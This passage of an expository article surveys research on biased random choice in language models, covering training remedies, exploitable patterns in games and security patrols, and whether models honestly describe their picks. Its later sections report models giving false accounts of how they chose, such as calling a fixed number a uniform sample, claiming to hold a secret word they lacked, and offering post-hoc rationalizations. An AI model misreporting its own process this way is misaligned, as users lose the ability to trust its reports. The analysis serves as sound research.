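−Σ p*(y) ln p(y)

where p*(y) is the target probability of answer y and p(y) is the model's. The sum is smallest when the two distributions match. For numbers from 1 to 10, the highest possible entropy is 2.30 nats. Training raised Llama 2 13B from 1.07 to 2.29, Gemma 7B from 1.16 to 2.28, and Mistral 7B from 1.88 to 2.30. All the experiments together took about 50 hours on one graphics processor.

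When Zhang and colleagues trained models on five kinds of random choice, such as names, fruits and dates, the models' answers to a sixth kind also became more varied. Some biases remained. When Llama 2 invented biographies, 966 out of 1,000 were of women before this training and 762 after it. The share of subjects born in 1985 fell from 76% to 21%. Training directly on balanced biographical details made the number of men and women nearly equal.

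This kind of training can damage other abilities. Zhang and colleagues found no substantial loss. But when Arabi and colleagues applied the same objective to the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B in September 2026, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 51% to 28%. They therefore turned to a reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

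Scoring a distribution this way raises a difficulty. If every answer receives the same score for how well the whole group matches the target, subtracting the average leaves zero for all of them, and the model learns nothing. Arabi and colleagues instead give each answer the reward

2 × (target share − share among the other answers)

Suppose the target is 70/30 and a group of ten answers contains nine As and one B. For each A, eight of the other nine answers are also A, so its reward is 2 × (0.7 − 0.89) = −0.38. The B has no match among the others, so its reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6. Subtracting the average reward of −0.28 leaves about −0.1 for each A and 0.88 for the B, so training makes B more likely.

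If all ten answers are A, they all have the same reward, and subtracting the average again leaves zero, so total collapse blocks this remedy too. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, hit the same problem at Meta when they trained Qwen3-4B to spread its mathematical solutions over five languages. The model wrote almost everything in English, so they first had to fine-tune it on examples in all five. They also found that training only for correct answers undid the spread, with the model drifting mostly to Chinese on one set of problems and to Spanish on another.

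About an hour of training on one graphics processor brought Qwen2.5-1.5B's draws much closer to its training targets. Arabi and colleagues measured how much further the draws were from the target than a perfect sampler's would be. This excess distance fell from 0.477 to 0.101 on most of the training targets, and the model lost almost no general ability. On kinds of distribution the model had not trained on, the excess fell only from 0.589 to 0.376. For the coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the share of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still about eight times the requested rate.

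Group size strongly affects how closely the trained model matches the requested distribution. In November 2026, Gao, Shi and colleagues proved in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group's average reward changes what training aims for. With two answers per group, any penalty for giving the same answer applies equally to both and cancels out. The remaining reward favors the option with the higher target, so training pushes the model to choose it every time. Under their analysis, the reward used by Arabi and colleagues would turn a 70/30 target into 80/20 with groups of four, but into 70.3/29.7 with the groups of 64 that Arabi and colleagues used.

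Gao and colleagues confirmed the problem by training Qwen3.5-9B on answers to international opinion surveys, using groups of two answers. The squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49 with ordinary GRPO. Their corrected version, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, reduced the error to 0.08. The same flaw affects methods that reward variety without setting a target distribution, such as the one in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which encourages good answers that differ from one another.

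### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Source of randomness | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number in the prompt | A program | One call with reasoning | Wrong arithmetic, mainly in small models |
| Generator worked out by hand | A supplied seed | Long reasoning | Errors on complicated distributions |
| Code tool | A generator in the sandbox | One run of code | Identical draws if the seed is fixed |
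| Verbalized rejection sampling | A program's coin and the model's sampler | One to two calls per draw on average | Biased decisions to accept |
| One random string | The model's sampler, over many tokens | A longer reply | Repeated strings and shortcuts |
| Two random strings | The model's sampler, over many tokens | A longer reply still | Strings that resemble each other |
| Von Neumann's method | The model's sampler, over many calls | 7.8 calls per fair flip at 85/15 | No result after total collapse |
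| Training | The model's sampler, at the answer | One to 50 processor-hours in these studies | Bias on unfamiliar requests |

If a program is already involved, it's usually simplest to let the program make the draw and give the model the result. The string methods are useful when a model has no tools and its user can't add a random number. But Guo and colleagues warn against using them for passwords, security keys or anything with money at stake, because someone who knows the prompt may be able to predict the strings. Training is the only one of these remedies that lets a model answer a plain request without extra text or calls. The training studies all used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, so it's unclear how well training would work on the largest assistants of late 2026.

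## Random choice when something depends on the outcome

Bias in a model's random choices can matter when the model picks which tax returns to audit or which server to inspect, because someone may profit from predicting the choice. Such bias rarely matters when a user only asks the model to pick a number.

In matching pennies, a game for two players, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and both reveal their coins at once. The first player wins a dollar from the second if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. Suppose the first player shows heads 85% of the time, as often as GPT-4o gave heads in a plain coin flip. The second player can then show tails every time, winning 85% of rounds and losing 15%, for an average profit of 70 cents a round. If the first player instead shows each side half the time, independently in each round, the second player's average profit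 is zero whichever sides they show.

Choosing between moves with set probabilities is called a mixed strategy, and always making the same move is a pure strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

### The patrol and quiz tests

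Gu and colleagues applied the same idea to computer security. Their prompt told the model that it was a patrol agent and had to choose one of four servers, A to D, to inspect. It also told the model to select each server with equal probability, so that an adaptive attacker could not exploit its behaviour. The researchers sent this prompt to each of three Gemini models in 1,024 separate calls. They then calculated how often an attacker who knew the inspection rates would succeed.

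An attack succeeds unless the model is inspecting the server under attack. If the model inspects server i with probability pᵢ, an attack on that server succeeds with probability 1 − pᵢ. The attacker does best by targeting the server with the lowest inspection probability, where the success rate is 1 − min pᵢ. The four probabilities add up to 1, so the lowest is at most 1/4, and the attacker can always succeed at least 75% of the time. The model can hold the attacker to 75% only by inspecting all four servers with equal probability.

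| Model | Share of inspections, server B | Share, least inspected server | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 3.4% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Chance explains very little of this. A patrol that chose servers uniformly at random would score about 77% over 1,024 calls, because one server would end up with slightly fewer inspections than the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70% of calls and B in 30%, and almost never inspected A or D.

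These success rates are calculated rather than measured in actual attacks. They assume that the attacker knows the model's habits, but learning them would not take long. A uniformly random patrol would leave any given server uninspected for 20 requests in a row only 0.3% of the time, so a gap that long would be a strong hint that the patrol is uneven.

In the quiz test, Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro to write a multiple-choice question with four options and give the correct answer. The correct answer was usually C. A student who knew nothing could beat the 25% expected from guessing by always marking C. The prompt didn't ask for a random position, so the models did not disobey an instruction, but anyone setting a test would want the positions to vary.

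### Naming the strategy and playing it

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Alonso Silva's *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024), an early test, found that models that could state this strategy did not play it. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports that models also worked out the right strategy for a version of matching pennies but failed to carry it out.

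Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test, in *The Illusion of Randomness*. They asked 20 models to reason about the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors and then choose a move, with 100 calls per model. All 20 correctly said that the equilibrium is to play each move one third of the time. The total variation distance between their moves and that equilibrium ranged from 0.107 for GPT-4 Turbo to the maximum of 0.667 for Qwen2.5-Max, which chose the same move every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini also scored above 0.6. A perfect sampler would average about 0.06 over 100 calls.

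If the opponent picks each move with equal probability, every move does equally well, so a model that explains the equilibrium and then picks rock has neither contradicted itself nor made a mistake in that game. The prompt also asked for one exact action and did not tell the model to randomize. Picking rock becomes a problem only over many games, when the opponent can expect it.

Guo and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias. "Paper" was the most common of the three words in every text collection they checked, but most models favoured rock, so word frequency alone can't explain the bias. Eleven of the 20 models favoured rock regardless of the order in which the prompt listed the moves. When the researchers replaced the moves with meaningless strings of letters, the choices were still uneven. In further tests with those strings, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 tended to pick the first option,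 and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the middle one. With the ordinary words, GPT-4.5 tended to choose the move that beat the first one listed. For example, it chose paper in about 70% of calls when rock came first.

Telling a model to be random can make it more predictable. In *Playing games with Large language models*, Vidler and Walsh (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o-mini play each other 100 times under each of several prompts, with no record of earlier games.

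| Instruction | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a move | 75% | 10% | 16% | 55% |
| Randomly choose a move | 90% | 7% | 4% | 79% |
| Randomly choose; the optimal strategy is to randomize | 87% | 4% | 10% | 78% |

Against the second prompt, an opponent who always played paper would have won about 90% of games and lost about 4%.

Two copies with the same habit can't exploit each other, but they tie most of their games. In a match of 1,000 games with a different prompt, where each copy could see the full history, 80% of the games were ties. The copies won 92 and 104 games, while two players choosing uniformly at random would win about 333 each. The copies played rock 87% of the time, paper 12% and scissors 1%, and two independent players with those rates would tie in 0.87² + 0.12² + 0.01², or 77%, of games. This shared habit explains most of the ties more simply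 than Vidler and Walsh's suggestion that the models were deliberately avoiding losses.

Post-training seems to make this weakness worse. West and Potts had their Llama 3.1 models play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to each model's probabilities. The post-trained versions did worse than the base models, and in some rounds they gave one move a higher probability than the base models ever did. Adding randomness helps. Misaki and Akiba's random-string prompt protected a model against an opponent that looked for patterns over 100 games.

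### Deciding to mix and managing to

A player can fail at a mixed strategy by not deciding to randomize, or by trying to randomize and failing. Yang (2025) argues in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* that earlier studies often confused these two failures. In November 2026, the economist Joshua Foster tested for them separately in *Do Language Models Mix?*, using three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three with downloadable weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning).

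The first test was a lopsided version of matching pennies, in which one player, called Row, has a much larger prize for one outcome. In one version, the prizes were:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

The $80 prize should not affect how often Row plays Top in equilibrium, even though it makes Top look attractive. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns an average of 20 − 10p dollars from Left and 10 + 10p from Right. These are equal only when p is ½, and at any other value Column can profit by favouring one side. Row's prizes do not appear in this calculation, but they do affect how often Column plays Left. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row earns an average of 10 + 70q dollars from Top and 20 − 10q from Bottom, which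 are equal when q is 1/8.

With reasoning on and no tools, all six models played Top in at least 95% of calls when Row's largest prize had this relative size. People make the same mistake. In a 2001 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96% of participants chose Top. A Column player who expects this can earn almost $20 a game by always playing Right, instead of the equilibrium average of $15.

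Foster read a sample of the replies, and in all those from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model worked out the equilibrium and then argued for a single move. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, and continued, "But since I have to pick one". As in rock-paper-scissors, this is defensible in a single game, and the prompt described a one-time decision. The danger arises when many people use the same model, because an opponent who has studied one copy can use that knowledge against the others.

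The second test had no opponent or prizes. The prompt gave a probability for each of two letters and asked the model to choose one. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the likelier letter, and GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 calls. Models tested in late 2026 therefore still treated a 70/30 request as a question about which option is more likely, at least when they had no tool for generating random numbers.

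Giving the models such a tool almost solved the second problem. The average error in their choice frequencies fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what a perfect sampler would show in samples of this size. In the game, the tool helped only when the model chose to use it. Gemma 4 called it in 98% of decisions when Row's top prize was no larger than the other top prizes, but in only 7% when Row's was larger. Claude Haiku 5.5 called the tool nearly every time, and Foster found no statistically clear profit for an opponent playing against Haiku or GPT-6 Luna. Against the other four models, an informed opponent could still earn an estimated 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium.

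### Habit or preference

A model may choose an option because of what follows from choosing it, or out of habit because of the option's letter, wording or place in a list. One set of answers can't show which, but swapping the labels and comparing the answers can.

Suppose heads gives a prize to Ann and tails gives it to Ben, and a model answers heads in 85% of calls. The researcher then swaps the names, so that heads gives the prize to Ben. If the model is only biased towards heads, it will still answer heads in 85% of calls, and Ann's share of the prizes will fall from 85% to 15%. If it is only biased towards Ann, it will answer heads in 15% of calls, and Ann's share will stay at 85%. If it has both biases, Ann's share will be between 15% and 85%.

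Averaging over the swaps without looking at each version can hide a habit completely. In Foster's game with equal top prizes, the models played Top about half the time overall, the same rate as perfect mixing. Gemma 4 reached that rate by choosing the first option in the list in all 1,440 calls as Row, because Top came first in half of them. When Row's prize grew, the models chose Top regardless of its letter or position in the list, so they were responding to the prizes.

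The patrol test can't make this distinction because the letters and their order stayed the same and no server mattered more than another. Gemini's preference for B and C could come from the letters or from their middle positions. Guo and colleagues' reordered prompts can separate the effect of a word from the effect of its position, but every move in their game was equally good. The earlier study of choices between two people comes closer to making it, because most of its models tended to keep choosing the same person after the researchers swapped the order.

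A model's response to a prize does not show that the model wants it. Foster's prompt described the model as a player earning dollars, but the model received no money. Multiplying every prize by ten changed each model's average choice by at most 4.4 percentage points.

### A coin that assigns a task

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic used swapped outcomes to test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences affect a coin flip. They wrote the start of a user's message that asked for one of two tasks, depending on the coin. In the published example, heads meant calculating the probability of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply. Anthropic's earlier tests had ranked the dice task among the model's most preferred and the poisoning task among its least preferred. The message stopped just before the user reported the result,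 and the model had to continue it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time, "tails" 1%, and something else 11%. On its own, this example is weak evidence of a preference, because models often produce more heads than tails when nothing depends on the outcome.

To deal with that problem, the researchers paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones in the full experiment. They tested each pair with heads assigned to the preferred task and again with tails assigned to it, for a total of 50 variants. They divided the probability of the preferred outcome by the combined probability of heads and tails, which gives 0.88/0.89, or about 99%, in the published example. Across the variants, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the preferred outcome a substantially higher probability, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. A bias toward heads can't explain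 this, because tails led to the preferred task in half the variants. The comparison with the base model also suggests that the effect came from post-training.

The text described a user flipping a coin, and a good predictor should give each side an equal chance. Nobody had asked the model to choose a side. The model was also writing the user's words, while post-training mainly concerns the assistant's replies.

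The researchers see the result as evidence against the view that a post-trained model only predicts text. They offer three explanations, which draw on theories of the assistant as a character that the network writes. The network itself may have acquired preferences that match the assistant's. It may have learned to predict situations that turn out as the assistant would like. Or the assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes, including other speakers' words. They think the result does little to show which explanation is right.

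A narrower explanation is that the model avoids text that leads towards harm. The same researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, even outside a conversation. In the published coin example, "tails" also leads towards harmful text. Pairing a preferred task with a harmless but tedious one would test this explanation, since avoiding harm would give the model no reason to favour either side. A coin that assigned the work to someone else would test whether the effect depends on the assistant having to do it.

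## What models say about how they chose

Models often produce text about how they made a random pick, such as a promise to choose at random, reasoning before the choice, or an explanation afterwards. Researchers can score a forecast like "each number has a 1% chance" against how often the model picks each number. Most other statements of this kind appear in the research only as examples, but *To Compare, or Not to Compare* measured how skewed the choices were in replies that described them as random.

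### Reasoning on the way to a number

Gu and colleagues print several replies from Gemini and Qwen3 models asked for a single draw. The models often describe the target distribution correctly, then attribute the draw to an imaginary device. In one summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, an "internal pseudo-random number generator" produces a 3, but the model answers 8. In another summary, an imagined die lands on 1, but the answer is 4.

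The network can't call the sampler's random-number generator or read its numbers, so the summaries are wrong about where the number came from. The mismatched answers are harder to interpret because Google shows summaries of Gemini's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and a summary might omit a late change of number. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models may be overthinking.

Some of the Qwen3 replies describe the choice more accurately. Qwen3-32B wrote that it would choose a number that "appears random" and gave 0.7421. Qwen3-14B, asked for a letter, used an old method for generating pseudorandom numbers. It squared 1234 to get 1,522,756, took 2275 as the middle digits, divided by 26, and turned the remainder of 13 into the letter m. The model chose both the starting number and which digits counted as the middle, so the arithmetic is less impartial than it looks. The usual method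 pads the square to eight digits, which would make the middle four 5227 and the letter a. The model had reasoned at length before writing this reply, so it may already have settled on m.

One of the printed statements can be checked against counts. In the test where Qwen3-8B always answered 42, one reply included a note calling the number a randomly generated sample from the uniform distribution. The note was false, but a single printed reply doesn't show how often the model added such a note.

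### Reasons for picks that had none

In the RandomBench study, Zheng and colleagues write that models often accompany their skewed picks with "fluent post-hoc rationalizations", but they didn't measure this. Their prompts asked only for a label, and their evidence is a few remarks that Kimi K2.5 and Doubao Seed 1.6 added without being asked.

In one task, the prompt asked for a random choice among four buttons in an image that also contained the words "Please be sure to select B". Kimi K2.5 avoided B in English, and its output in two calls gave the reason that the request for a random choice overrode the text in the image. That reading is sensible, but a random choice would still land on B a quarter of the time.

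Another task used the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two identical dots look different in size because of the circles around them. In a few English calls, Kimi K2.5 wrote that it had picked the dot surrounded by larger circles because that dot looked bigger, though people usually see the opposite. Zheng and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the surrounding circles drove the model's preference. But Kimi's normalized entropy on this task in English was 0.98, which corresponds to a split of about 29 to 21. Fifty flips of a fair coin often give a split at least that uneven, so the counts barely show the preference that Kimi explained.

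A model can easily explain a pick it has just made, whether or not the explanation is true, because the pick is already in the text and the model only has to continue with something that fits it. To test whether the explanation draws on anything besides the pick, researchers could replace the pick with a different one and see whether the model explains that just as fluently. Anthropic has run a similar experiment with words instead of random picks.

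### Claiming to have thought of something

A model's claim that it has already made a choice is easier to test, because its later answers should be consistent with that choice. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses the game of twenty questions as an example. The user asks the model to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. According to the paper, the model doesn't commit to an object at the start. It gives answers that fit the earlier ones, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all.

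The paper's evidence is that when the user regenerates that last reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits the same answers. This would be hard to explain if the model had fixed one object at the start. The paper offers this as an illustration and gives no counts. Getting the same object every time wouldn't show that the model had fixed it at the start, because the model might simply tend to name that object.

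Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested the idea on 17 models, all released by April 2025. They asked each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. They then inserted a fixed reply in which the model claimed to have done so, and asked whether the number was 1. They asked about each of the other numbers in separate conversations, with 200 conversations per number.

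An honest player who has a number in mind says "yes" to that number and "no" to the other nine. The probabilities of "yes" across the ten questions must add up to 1, even if the player favors some numbers. The total was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, which answered "no" to nearly every number, including the one they were supposed to have chosen. Each "no" is a good guess because each number has only a one-in-ten chance of being right, but the ten answers can't all be true.

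The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came much closer, with a total of 1.085:

| Number asked about | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" | 0% | 0% | 4% | 5.5% | 5% | 20% | 60.5% | 12.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

These answers resemble those of a player who usually thinks of 7, but the answers for other ranges do not. The yes rates added up to 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3, an average of 73% per number. They added up to 2.03 for 1 to 9 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. A model holding a number in mind would have a total near 1, but a total near 1 doesn't prove that it is holding one. A model that always said yes to 7 and no to everything else would score exactly 1 without remembering anything.

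The test has two other weaknesses. The researchers wrote the model's claim that it had chosen a number, so the results don't show how often models make that claim themselves. The prompt also told the model not to reveal the number, so the model might deny the right number to keep it secret. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a total far from 1 could mean either that the model has no number or that its answers are dishonest.

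Huang and colleagues also played a longer game in which the model had to think of an object and answer questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself within 250 questions in 173 of 200 games. When they told GPT-4o which object it had and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 145 games. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from mistakes in the comparisons, although Huang and colleagues attribute them mainly to the lack of a stored object.

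### Where a choice could be kept

In an ordinary chat, the model's next reply depends on the conversation so far. If the number the model says it picked isn't stated there, nothing in the conversation distinguishes a model that "has" 3 from one that "has" 7. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a proof. Suppose two secret words both fit the conversation, and the player guesses a letter that only one of them contains. The correct reply depends on which word is the secret one, but the model works from the same text either way. The probability of each reply is therefore the same in both cases, so the model can't be right about both words.

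The proof requires the secret to vary between conversations with identical text. A model that used "planet" in every game could answer every guess correctly without storing anything, because the same text would always lead it to the same word. This is plausible, since GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, named "planet" more often than any other word when asked to reveal its secret.

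Stored activations have the same limitation. Software often keeps the activations from earlier text to avoid recomputing them, and they could in principle represent a number that the model never wrote. But the network computes them from the text, so identical conversations produce essentially the same activations. They could hold a favourite number, but not one picked at random for each game, unless the pick affected the wording.

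A model can make a new choice in its hidden reasoning, because sampling helps produce that text. The choice lasts only if the system keeps the reasoning for the next turn, and chat services usually discard it. Baldelli and colleagues compared systems with and without this kind of memory in Hangman. After four turns, they split each conversation into several copies. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the clues. The model passed if it confirmed the word revealed in the first copy and rejected the rest.

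| Model | Visible chat only | Earlier reasoning kept | Private notes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

Each figure covers 50 games. In the last column, the model rewrote a short set of notes after every turn. The notes helped less when the model played a patient with a hidden illness. Qwen3 32B passed 18% of those games with notes and 12% without them.

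On 25 November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues also tried Hangman on three commercial chat services, running GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three claimed to have a word and answered a question about the letter A. According to the summary of its reasoning, Gemini chose GALAXY in the first turn, but in the second it treated JUNGLE as the secret word and replied that there was no A. Gemini therefore did have a word in mind when it claimed to, but the system then discarded it.

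### Words put in a model's mouth

In an Anthropic experiment described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model's account of its own output depends on anything besides the visible text. He showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The models typically called it an accident, which was correct.

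Lindsey then repeated the test, but while the model processed the original sentence, he added an activation pattern representing "bread", taken from a context where the model was about to talk about bread. The visible conversation stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.1 now called the word an accident significantly less often, and in the printed examples it said the word was intentional. It also gave a reason why bread had come to mind, although the real cause was Lindsey's intervention. In one example, it then backed away from its explanation.

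Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, with several controls. Injecting an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, and neither did injecting the right word after the inserted reply instead of before it. The model could also still copy the original sentence, so the injection hadn't overwritten the text. Of the models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect.

The result shows that a model's answer to "did you mean it?" can depend on earlier activations. Those activations may not be a record of what the model was going to say. The injection may have made "bread" seem to fit the sentence, so the model could have judged the word plausible without consulting any earlier plan. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities, from working out the answer again from the original text to looking up a stored intention, and the experiment doesn't show where the models fall in that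 range.

Other results from the same study suggest such access is unreliable. When Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one, the model detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, even with the best settings. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 replies seemed to reflect the concept.

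Models can also represent a word in their activations without writing it. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence. The activations matched the pattern for aquariums more closely than when he told the model not to think about them, and the match faded before the network's final layer. A number in a guessing game might persist in the same way. But the prompt named aquariums, so the model didn't have to choose the word or remember a choice that wasn't in the text.

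None of these experiments involved a random pick but, unlike the RandomBench remarks, they provide a known cause to compare with the explanation. A similar test for random numbers could insert 58 as the model's pick, ask why it chose that number, and compare the reply with its explanation for a 42 that it produced itself.

### False reports, stock phrases and lies

If a model says that it chose 42 at random, or that it has thought of a word, the statement might be a false report, a conventional phrase or a lie. Each possibility would require different evidence to establish.

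A report is false if it misdescribes the process the model used. Showing this requires a record of the process, but not knowledge of the model's motives. Qwen3-8B's note about a uniform sample is one example. Gemini 3 gave another when the researchers challenged it about its Hangman word. It said it had been checking letters against any word that fit the board rather than one specific word, but its reasoning summary had named JUNGLE as the word.

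A conventional phrase is a usual part of a game or polite reply, like a shop assistant's "happy to help", and appears whether or not it is true. Gemini 3 claimed to have a word when its reasoning contained one, and GPT-5.1 made the same claim without showing any reasoning. GPT-5.1 later described its claim as "role-play". A better test would compare one model with and without private notes. If it claimed to have a word equally often either way, the user could not infer from the claim whether the word existed.

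To be lying, the model would have to represent, in some form, that it had no word, and claim to have one in order to mislead. The evidence from Baldelli and colleagues, who call the models' behaviour "deceptive compliance", doesn't establish a lie. The models admitted having no word only after a prompt that explained the problem and asked them to admit it, so they may have been agreeing with the user, as models often do. Giving the same prompt to a model that does have a word in its private notes would help test this explanation, because a confession there would be false.

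Shanahan and colleagues propose repeating a question to tell whether a model is making up its answer or has wrong information in its weights. The answers should vary in the first case, while the model should give the same wrong answer each time in the second. This test doesn't work for random picks, because a model with a strong favourite repeats it without having wrong information in its weights.

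Their test for deception is more useful here. They imagine a model playing a dishonest car dealer with two buyers. One buyer knows only the car's mileage and the other only its age, so the dealer has to mislead each about the fact they don't know. In Hangman, researchers could tell the model in some games that the player can read its private notes, and in others that the player can't. If a model with empty notes claimed to have a word only when the player couldn't check, that would be evidence of deception, at least in the role the model was playing.

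## Whether the speaker of "I'll choose randomly" can intend it

"I'll choose randomly" can be a lie or a broken promise only if the speaker could have intended to choose randomly. Whether it could depends on what the sentence means, what intending involves, and what "I" refers to in a chat with a language model.

### Three readings of the sentence

Suppose a user asks for a number from 1 to 100 and a model replies, "I'll choose randomly: 42." On the no-reason reading, the reply means that the speaker will pick a number without any reason to prefer it. On the chance reading, it means that the speaker will let a chance process settle the answer. On the equal-odds reading, it means that every number is equally likely, so the answers would spread evenly if the same conversation were repeated many times.

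Different readings of "random" are easy to confuse, and the blog post *Decision-Time for the Donkey* finds this confusion in the work of the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Rescher called a choice random when the evidence for each option was equally strong, but he also wanted people to check the randomness of important selections empirically. Counting results can test a selection device, but it can't show whether someone had equally good reasons for each option.

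A user who can't decide between two films only needs "randomly" to mean "for no particular reason", because either film will do. But the organizer of a raffle with 100 tickets needs each ticket to have an equal chance. If GPT-4o drew the winning ticket the way it answered Jang and colleagues' plain request for a random number, ticket 42 would win 78% of the time.

### Picking without a reason

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called the no-reason reading "picking" in their 1977 article "Picking and Choosing". The puzzle of how people can do this is much older. The medieval theologian al-Ghazali imagined a man in front of two equally tempting dates, and a later version has a donkey starving between two bales of hay. People do take one of the dates, so they must have some way to act when they have no reason to prefer either option.

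The number a model gives most often has a cause in its training, and philosophers disagree about whether a selection with a hidden cause still counts as picking. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, criticizes the social theorist Jon Elster for suggesting that something like visual prominence might explain which option a person picks. Champagne argues that adding such a cause turns picking into choosing. By that standard, a model whose training had made 42 stand out would not be picking it.

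Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, takes the opposite view. He argues that when reasons fail to single out an option, people fall back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. His account fits ordinary life better. A right-handed shopper choosing between two identical cans may tend to take the one on the right without noticing. The habit explains the result, but it isn't the shopper's reason for it. If a favourite number works the same way, a model can answer 42 in nearly every call and still pick without a reason.

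Trying to seem random is a bigger problem for the no-reason reading, because it gives the speaker a reason to prefer some numbers to others and so turns a pick into a choice. Qwen3-32B's reply about choosing a number that "appears random" included such a reason. The people in Kubovy and Psotka's survey may have had one too, if they chose 7 because it would seem spontaneous.

Swanepoel and Corks (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency* that an agent faced with a tie between equally good options can create a reason for one of them by an act of will, and that current AI systems can't. If they are right, models lack one mark of agency. But a model doesn't need to create a reason to prefer 58 in order to answer a request for a random number. A person who settles a tie by flipping a coin doesn't create such a reason either, and still does what was asked.

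### What a peaked distribution contradicts

Most of the evidence of bias is compatible with reading "randomly" as "by chance". A weighted coin still lands by chance, and the sampler could have given GPT-4o's users a number other than 42. This reading fails when the software always takes the highest-scoring token, as it does at temperature 0, and nearly fails when one answer has almost all the probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 200 identical answers don't rule out chance, because a model that gave other numbers 1% of the time would still give 200 identical answers in about 13% of such tests.

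A peaked distribution contradicts the equal-odds reading, even though a conversation contains only one draw. A loaded die is loaded even if nobody rolls it more than once, because its odds depend on its shape and weight. Further rolls are a way to measure those odds. Similarly, the text so far, the network's weights and the sampler's settings fix the odds of a model's answer. Calls that share all of these have the same odds, so the frequencies of their answers are evidence about the odds in each call.

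The answer frequencies from 200 calls apply to a single conversation, whether the speaker is the model or the conversation itself. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to a model or a piece of hardware. If so, 200 calls involve 200 speakers. A survey of 200 people can't show how predictable each person is, but these speakers all start with the same weights and the same text, so each has the same odds of saying 42.

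A reasoning model may settle on 42 in its hidden reasoning before it writes "I'll choose randomly" in its visible reply. By then, 42 is nearly certain to be its answer. The sentence might still describe how the model chose, but it wrongly places the choice in the future, so "I chose randomly" would be more accurate. If the sentence is read as a claim of equal odds, it is best judged over complete calls, including the reasoning.

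### What intending requires

The philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) discusses a runner who intends to finish a marathon and knows that the race will wear down a pair of sneakers. The runner plans around finishing and looks for ways to do it, but doesn't look for ways to wear down the sneakers.

By this standard, a speaker who intends to choose randomly should look for a way to do so. The surplus of 42s would be a side effect that the speaker was not aiming at, like the runner's worn sneakers. The comparison is imperfect because the runner expects the wear, while a model may show no sign of expecting the surplus.

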